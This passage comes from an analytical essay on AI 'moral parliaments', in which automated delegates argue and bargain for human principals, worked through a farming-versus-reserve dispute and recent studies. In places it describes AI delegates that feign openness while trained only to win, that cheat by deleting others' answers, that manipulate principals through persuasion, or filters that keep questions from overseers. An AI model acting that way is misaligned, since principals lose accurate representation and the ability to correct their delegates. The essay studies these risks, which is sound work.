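Training matters as well as strength. As far as their descriptions show, all the agents were general-purpose models playing roles set by a few lines of instructions, with no real principals to answer to. A developer could train a delegate to keep its principals' values and to change its factual beliefs only in response to evidence. A developer could also train one to win, which might produce a closed delegate that only pretends to listen. The present results don't rule out either outcome.

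A parliament could apply the same controls to its own delegates, which is impossible with people. It could run each debate several times with the delegates hearing one another and several times with them isolated, then discount any change of position that happens about as often in both. The remaining changes would be due to the other delegates, but some might still be conformity. To find those, the parliament would have to run the debate again with the delegates seeing only one another's verdicts, without the arguments.

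## Procedures that use both argument and bargaining

Repeating a debate can show which changes of position the other delegates caused. The parliament must still decide which changes count and how to settle the remaining disputes. Most proposals combine argument with a bargain or a vote, but they differ in who argues, what the arguments may change, and when the result becomes binding.

| Arrangement | Who speaks | What may change | When the result binds |
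|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, then a bargain | Delegates | Beliefs about the world | When the delegates make a deal |
| Reflection, then a parliament | People, and later delegates for the views they reach | Beliefs and values, before anyone takes a seat | When the new parliament decides |
| Argument with ratification | Delegates, who report to their principals | Beliefs at once, values when the principals approve | When the principals have answered and the parliament decides |
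| A bargain open to revision | Delegates, who meet again later | Anything, between sessions | At once, but only until the next session |

A new version of the reserve dispute has both a factual and a moral part. Farming still has 60 seats, but the 40 conservation seats are now split between a delegation of 30 that wants every species to survive and a delegation of 10 that cares about each individual animal. Nobody gets anything without a deal. The new farming method can cover all or part of the reserve, but both conservation delegations mistakenly believe it would drive out most of the wildlife. As before, the delegates therefore reject the method and farm 60% of the land in the ordinary way. The farmers get 0.6 and each conservation delegation gets 0.4.

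In fact, the method would save nearly every species but only three in ten animals. Used on the whole reserve, it is worth 0.8 to the farmers, 0.8 to the species delegation and 0.3 to the animal delegation. The case raises a factual question about what the method does to the wildlife and a moral question about whether losing so many animals matters if their species survive.

### Facts first, then a bargain

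If the delegates argue about the facts before they bargain, they will learn from a good survey what the method does, and the bargaining formula will then favour using it everywhere. The farmers and the species delegation do much better than before, but the animal delegation drops to 0.3, from the 0.4 it got when everybody was wrong about the method.

Its ten seats are too few to change this. Leaving a small share of the reserve wild reduces the farmers' gain by that same proportion. It raises the species delegation's gain by a quarter of that proportion (0.2/0.8) and the animal delegation's by more than twice that proportion (0.7/0.3). If the animal delegation holds *a* of the 40 conservation seats, the formula leaves some land wild only when

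0.25 × (40 − *a*) + 2.33 × *a* > 60

which takes more than 24 seats.

A different disagreement point would protect the minority much better. Suppose that if talks fail, 60% of the reserve becomes ordinary farmland and 40% stays wild, in line with the seats. The animal delegation can then refuse any deal worth less than 0.4 to it, so the others have to leave at least a seventh of the reserve wild. They would still be better off than with no deal.

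Somebody has to choose between these fallbacks, and the survey can't settle which one to use. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that choosing a rule for combining people's preferences is itself a moral decision, as is choosing whose preferences to include and how to measure them. Developers who let the public decide in order to avoid doing moral philosophy still make moral choices when they design the procedure, and those choices are harder to see.

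The factual stage involves moral choices too. Baum and Slavkovik describe a content moderation system that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. The system has to settle which features of the picture matter before it can weigh them. The reserve survey has the same problem. The surveyors will report that the method spares nearly all the wildlife if they count species, but destroys most of it if they count animals. Both reports are accurate, so the delegates should insist on seeing both.

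The other weakness is delay. While the survey continues, the reserve presumably stays wild, which is what both conservation delegations want, and they can always ask for another season of data. If the farmers could plough in the meantime, they would have the same reason to delay. A deadline prevents this, but then a side that benefits from a mistake only has to defend it until the deadline. The procedure also never requires anyone to answer the animal delegation's moral argument.

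### Reflection before anyone takes a seat

That argument might do better if people considered it before the parliament met. In a guest essay on morally reflective AI for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog suggests a parliament based on people's considered views, but only if there are no moral facts. If there are any, Bentham's Bulldog wants AI systems to discover and follow them.

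If there are no moral facts, an AI system should decide as a parliament would if its seats were divided in proportion to the moral theories that "ideally reflective humans would reach". Suppose that, after such reflection, half of humanity would become totalists, who judge a population by its total welfare. Another 30% would hold a person-affecting view, on which there is no moral reason to create extra happy people. The other 20% would hold a critical-level view, on which an extra life is good only if its welfare is above some threshold. In a parliament of 100 seats, these views would get 50, 30 and 20 seats respectively.

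Most people have never considered these theories, so the AI system would have to predict which ones they would accept. Coherent extrapolated volition relied on a similar prediction, but the AI would act only where people's idealised wishes agreed. The parliament also includes delegates for conflicting wishes, so it can reach a decision even if people would still disagree after reflection.

If reflection gave farming 50 seats, the species delegation 15 and the animal delegation 35, the formula would leave about 18% of the reserve wild. If the same people reflected differently and the seats stayed as they were, it would leave none. The design of the reflection therefore matters as much as the bargaining afterwards. Reflection could also remove a minority before the parliament meets. The community that regards doubt about its sacred river as a failing might lose all its seats to a view that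 its members are predicted to hold but would be ashamed of.

To guard against lock-in, Bentham's Bulldog wants humans who hand over important decisions early to keep a legal way to take control back, comparable to a constitutional convention, but opposes giving them a veto over particular decisions, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison is weakest if there are no moral facts, which is the case for which the essay proposes a parliament. Chess players agree on what counts as winning, but without moral facts, people who reject the parliament's decision may not be making a mistake.

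### Protecting people while they think

People who spend years reflecting may lose out to people who don't. Christiano's proposal to decouple deliberation from competition addresses this. He uses "deliberation" broadly, to include thinking about what one wants, learning from others and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. He fears that competition will speed up as AI systems take it over, and will push people towards whatever views help them win.

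Christiano would prefer to let AI systems compete on people's behalf while the people work out what they want. He considers the alternative, pausing competition until then, very hard because it would mean stopping even economic development that might later give somebody an advantage. In his example, Alice and Bob each have an AI system that reliably tries to do what its user intends. The systems earn money, build influence and keep their users safe while Alice and Bob take as long as they like to think. When Alice and Bob know what they want, they tell their systems how to use the influence. Ideally, their conclusions don't depend on who was winning in the meantime.

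At the reserve, each side's AI system could look after that side's money and legal claims while people spent ten years considering whether individual animals matter. But people would first need an interim bargain over what happens to the land during those years, because leaving it wild favours one side and farming it favours the other.

Christiano also acknowledges that Alice and Bob could miss their chance to agree. They might be willing to promise each other fair treatment while neither knows who will end up stronger, but if they talk slowly while their AI systems compete at full speed, one of them may be far ahead before they reach an agreement. He suggests that they could avoid finding out who won until they have agreed, though he describes ideas of this kind as pretty weird.

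Christiano also admits that persuasion fits neither category. Alice needs to talk to Bob, because he knows things that she doesn't and may have thought of better arguments. But talking also lets Bob filter what he tells her and play on her fears. It also gives each of them a reason to become smarter faster than the other, which is the kind of race that decoupling was supposed to prevent. An AI system that does what Alice intends won't solve this if Bob can change what she intends. He is not sure there is a clean answer. Alice and Bob could think separately for a long time, but then they wouldn't learn from each other, and either might return as an adversary. They could also agree in advance not to use certain kinds of manipulation.

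In the comments, a reader asked how Alice could know whether Bob, or an AI system acting for him, was deliberating in good faith or trying to manipulate her. The reader feared that persuasion might become powerful enough to prevent deliberation except in small groups whose members trusted one another, and that nobody outside those groups would believe what they had learned. Christiano replied that talking does give people an opportunity to compete, and that for groups the line between deliberation and competition isn't crisp, but he didn't say how Alice could tell good faith from manipulation.

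Another commenter, Wei Dai, questioned whether people can deliberate well without competition. Perhaps good habits of reasoning spread largely because societies that had them conquered or outperformed societies that didn't. If so, people protected from competition might drift into worse habits with nothing to correct them. Dai thought bad deliberation would probably destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to failures that are harder to avoid. Neither had much to base a number on.

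### Why reflection may not bring agreement

Even with unlimited time and protection, people might remain as divided as before. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill think it unlikely that most people would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it, even under reasonably good conditions.

People today widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and they can do so despite having different basic values because these things are useful for almost any purpose. For example, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants can both support a new hospital. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for a life of uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would find nearly worthless. People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under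 pressure from the US government, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

People have also done little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions. The walkers are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Superintelligent advice could help people avoid factual and logical errors, but they might choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do, or ignore advice they dislike. For example, someone who learned that years of ethical reflection would turn them against buying their partner a birthday present would probably still buy one.

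Their main argument applies whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the correct view would probably strike most people as alien, and they might refuse to act on it or avoid learning about it. If there are none, nothing leads different people to the same conclusion. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences count as happiness and which of them are best.

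This is a serious problem for anyone hoping for a single correct outcome, but a smaller one for a parliament. People at the reserve only need to agree on how much land to leave wild, and they may manage that even if their theories of value differ. Moorhouse and MacAskill are also discussing the very long run, when technology will have multiplied the options. Disagreements over a farming method may be easier to resolve, though if they are right, reflection could create new disagreements as well as resolve old ones.

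### Partial agreement, trade and threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about a world where only some people reach the correct view but everyone can trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant and fairly familiar society, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other reachable galaxies to the utilitarians, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade can also produce what they call hybrid goods, which serve two sets of values at once. People who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom might create a society whose members have both.

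The gains are smaller when two groups want similar things that can't be combined. In another of their examples, Annie and Bob both value worship but worship different gods. Each has more to gain from a deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, than from a deal with the other. The farming method is a hybrid good for the farmers and the species delegation, but not for the animal delegation. A method that also spared the animals would suit all three, so the animal delegation might achieve more by paying for research into one than by arguing.

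Majority rule could prevent such trades, because a majority may ban something that it values little and a minority values highly. Threats could do more harm. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can exploit his concern by threatening to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably wish that she had never been involved, whereas a trade would have left them both better off.

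The reserve formula shows how effective a threat could be. Suppose the farmers credibly threaten to keep caged animals nearby if talks fail, which lowers the animal delegation's fallback from 0 to −0.5. The formula would then leave no land wild, even if that delegation held all 40 conservation seats. Without the threat, 40 seats would have kept a seventh of the reserve wild.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that threats people carry out could destroy most of the future's value while using only a small part of its resources, if bad outcomes count for more than good ones or take fewer resources to produce. They expect people with good values to make fewer threats and so lose more through extortion. They doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, and admit that they haven't studied the problem closely. Writers are cautious about publishing on it because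 describing threats may encourage people to make them.

They consider trade after partial agreement the most likely route to a future that achieves most of its potential, but they don't consider it likely overall. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5% to 10% of what it could be.

### Debates between automated delegates

A parliament could let AI delegates argue on people's behalf instead of waiting for people to reflect. The 2023 proposal *Automated Parliaments* is an early design in which delegates debate and then vote. In its example, twenty people are stranded on an island with little food. The deontologist delegate proposes equal shares. The utilitarian changes this to shares based on the calories each person says they need, and the virtue ethicist adds that nobody should lie about their needs.

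The proposal describes several ways delegates could cheat. A delegate might delete the answer it was supposed to improve and write its own. A delegate that could only add text might add a sentence calling the previous answer immoral and recommending something else. The proposal also acknowledges that an automated parliament could fall into the kind of cycle that Newberry and Ord described.

The improvement the project reported in its test of the scoring step came from an uneven comparison. The versions of Claude, Bard and ChatGPT that had seen worked examples gave a separate score for each moral theory, while the versions they were compared with gave one score for all three. One test answer was that lying is wrong even when it hurts nobody. People scored it 1 for deontology, 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics, and no single number is close to all three. Some of the improvement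 must have come from allowing three scores instead of one.

Later experiments gave delegates to real or simulated people instead of theories. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) first ran 1,000 debates in which delegates for simulated citizens drafted policies on AI swarms, which are large groups of AI agents working together. The citizens were satisfied so easily that every debate ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers therefore switched to budgets, in which delegates had to divide an entire fund among four priorities, so more for one meant less for another.

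Across 5,947 of these debates, a delegate had more influence on the final budget if its citizen had told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Stating the citizen's preferred numbers also helped, but exaggerating them helped less. Delegates that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence, while those that ran on Mistral Large had less than the rest. Telling delegates to argue more analytically instead of with stories and emotion made no significant difference.

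Equal seats may therefore not give people equal influence. A parliament can limit the length of messages, vary the speaking order and run every delegate on the same model, but it can't easily stop people from telling their delegates to be stubborn. If everyone did so, stubbornness would presumably stop being an advantage, and delegates might reach far fewer compromises.

Anthis and colleagues then asked 746 people to try three ways of setting a budget: debating with four AI delegates themselves, sending a delegate in their place, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone. On average, they rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for debating themselves, 6.9 for sending a delegate and 6.1 for the single system. They considered sending a delegate about as fair as taking part, although one person felt that their delegate had been "steamrolled". People's own preferred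 budgets changed by 15.4 percentage points when they took part and by 13.9 when a delegate did. The gap is small, and some of the change may only reflect people answering the same question twice, but it fits the worry that people learn less from a debate they don't attend. None of them debated with another human, so the study can't show how they would have responded to a human opponent.

### Ratification when principals stay silent

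These debates had no ratification step. Adding one at the reserve would let the animal delegation argue its case, but delegates it persuaded could not move seats on their own. Suppose all 30 species delegates are convinced that each animal matters and ask their principals to approve the change. If all the principals approve, the animal delegation's view gets 40 seats and a seventh of the reserve stays wild. If the principals behind fewer than 15 seats approve, the argument saves no land.

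Everything then depends on whether the principals answer. The debating website Habermolt emails its users each week to encourage them to correct what their agents have said. Of 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, Low and colleagues found that only eight had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been content with what their agents wrote, and people might respond more often to a direct question about their values than to a weekly email. But if only about one in eleven answered, the parliament's rule about silence would largely decide the result:

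| Rule | Species seats that move | Share of the reserve left wild |
|---|---|---|
| Silence means consent, and everyone who answers objects | About 27 of 30 | 12% |
| Silence means refusal, and everyone who answers approves | About 3 of 30 | None |

If silence counts as consent, delegates can change people's values without their attention, but if it counts as refusal, hardly any argument will succeed. A parliament could instead ask a random sample of principals and pay them for their time, which would at least produce actual answers.

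Capture can also happen in the choice of which questions to put to principals. Each Habermolt email highlights one recent action, chosen by a language model that estimates which actions are most likely to misrepresent the user. This saves people from reading everything, but they may never notice a mistake that the model overlooks. Whoever controlled a similar filter in a parliament could keep awkward questions from principals without falsifying any votes.

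Minority views may disappear even earlier, when delegates write their opening statements. On Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote from a general memory of their users were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, and the people who gave interviews may have been unusual. But a delegate that writes what language models usually write might never make the animal delegation's argument, and then its principals couldn't ratify it. Longer user profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive, so an interview on the topic before each important debate looks like the better safeguard.

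### A bargain that stays open to revision

In the last arrangement, the delegates don't wait for surveys, reflection or replies. They make a deal based on their current beliefs and values, and meet again later. At the reserve, they would start with ordinary farming on 60% of the land. When the survey came in, they could switch to the new method. If people later cared more about individual animals, the next deal could leave more land wild.

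Farming can expand into a wild area much more easily than an old forest can grow back. Suppose the farmers' seats vary between 40 and 60 over the years, and that ploughed land stays ploughed. The farmed share rises to 0.6 the first time they hold 60 seats and stays there, so the long-run share matches the best result they ever had. Even if the rules let everyone reopen a deal, it may therefore be possible to change it in only one direction. The parliament could avoid this only by treating irreversible steps differently, for example by requiring broader agreement for them.

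Another problem, which Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, is that the same bargaining rule can give very different results at different dates. Suppose the farmers are poor today, need 30% of the reserve to feed themselves, and have no use for more. The Nash solution in the original two-sided example is then to farm 30%, since farming more would take land from the conservationists without benefiting the farmers. If the farmers later become rich, start to want land for its own sake, and value every hectare equally, the solution rises to 60%. The conservationists would therefore prefer a permanent deal now, while farmers who expected to become rich would prefer one they could reopen.

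Revision also makes some trades impossible. The river's supporters might back an irrigation canal this year in exchange for open gates next year, but not if the farmers can reopen the deal once they have the canal. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make iron-clad contracts possible, which would allow such trades even between people who don't trust each other. These contracts could also make a bad deal permanent. Christiano expects the avoidable losses from bad deliberation to come mainly from the ability to lock in a poor view, so he is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment, though he calls this paternalistic.

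Finally, a parliament that revises its decisions needs to know why its principals want a change. Habermolt can't distinguish a user who is correcting the agent's mistake from one who has changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking the user. The difference would matter a great deal at the reserve. If the delegate misreported its principals' views, the original deal never had their support, and they have a claim to have it corrected, perhaps with compensation. If the principals have changed their minds since, the deal was fair when the delegates made it, and the others may reasonably ask for something in return for reopening it. Habermolt also applies a correction only to an agent's future contributions, so the user has to find and fix earlier ones individually. This takes more work the more debates an agent has joined, and it would take far more for the principals of a delegate that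 had voted on hundreds of connected bargains.
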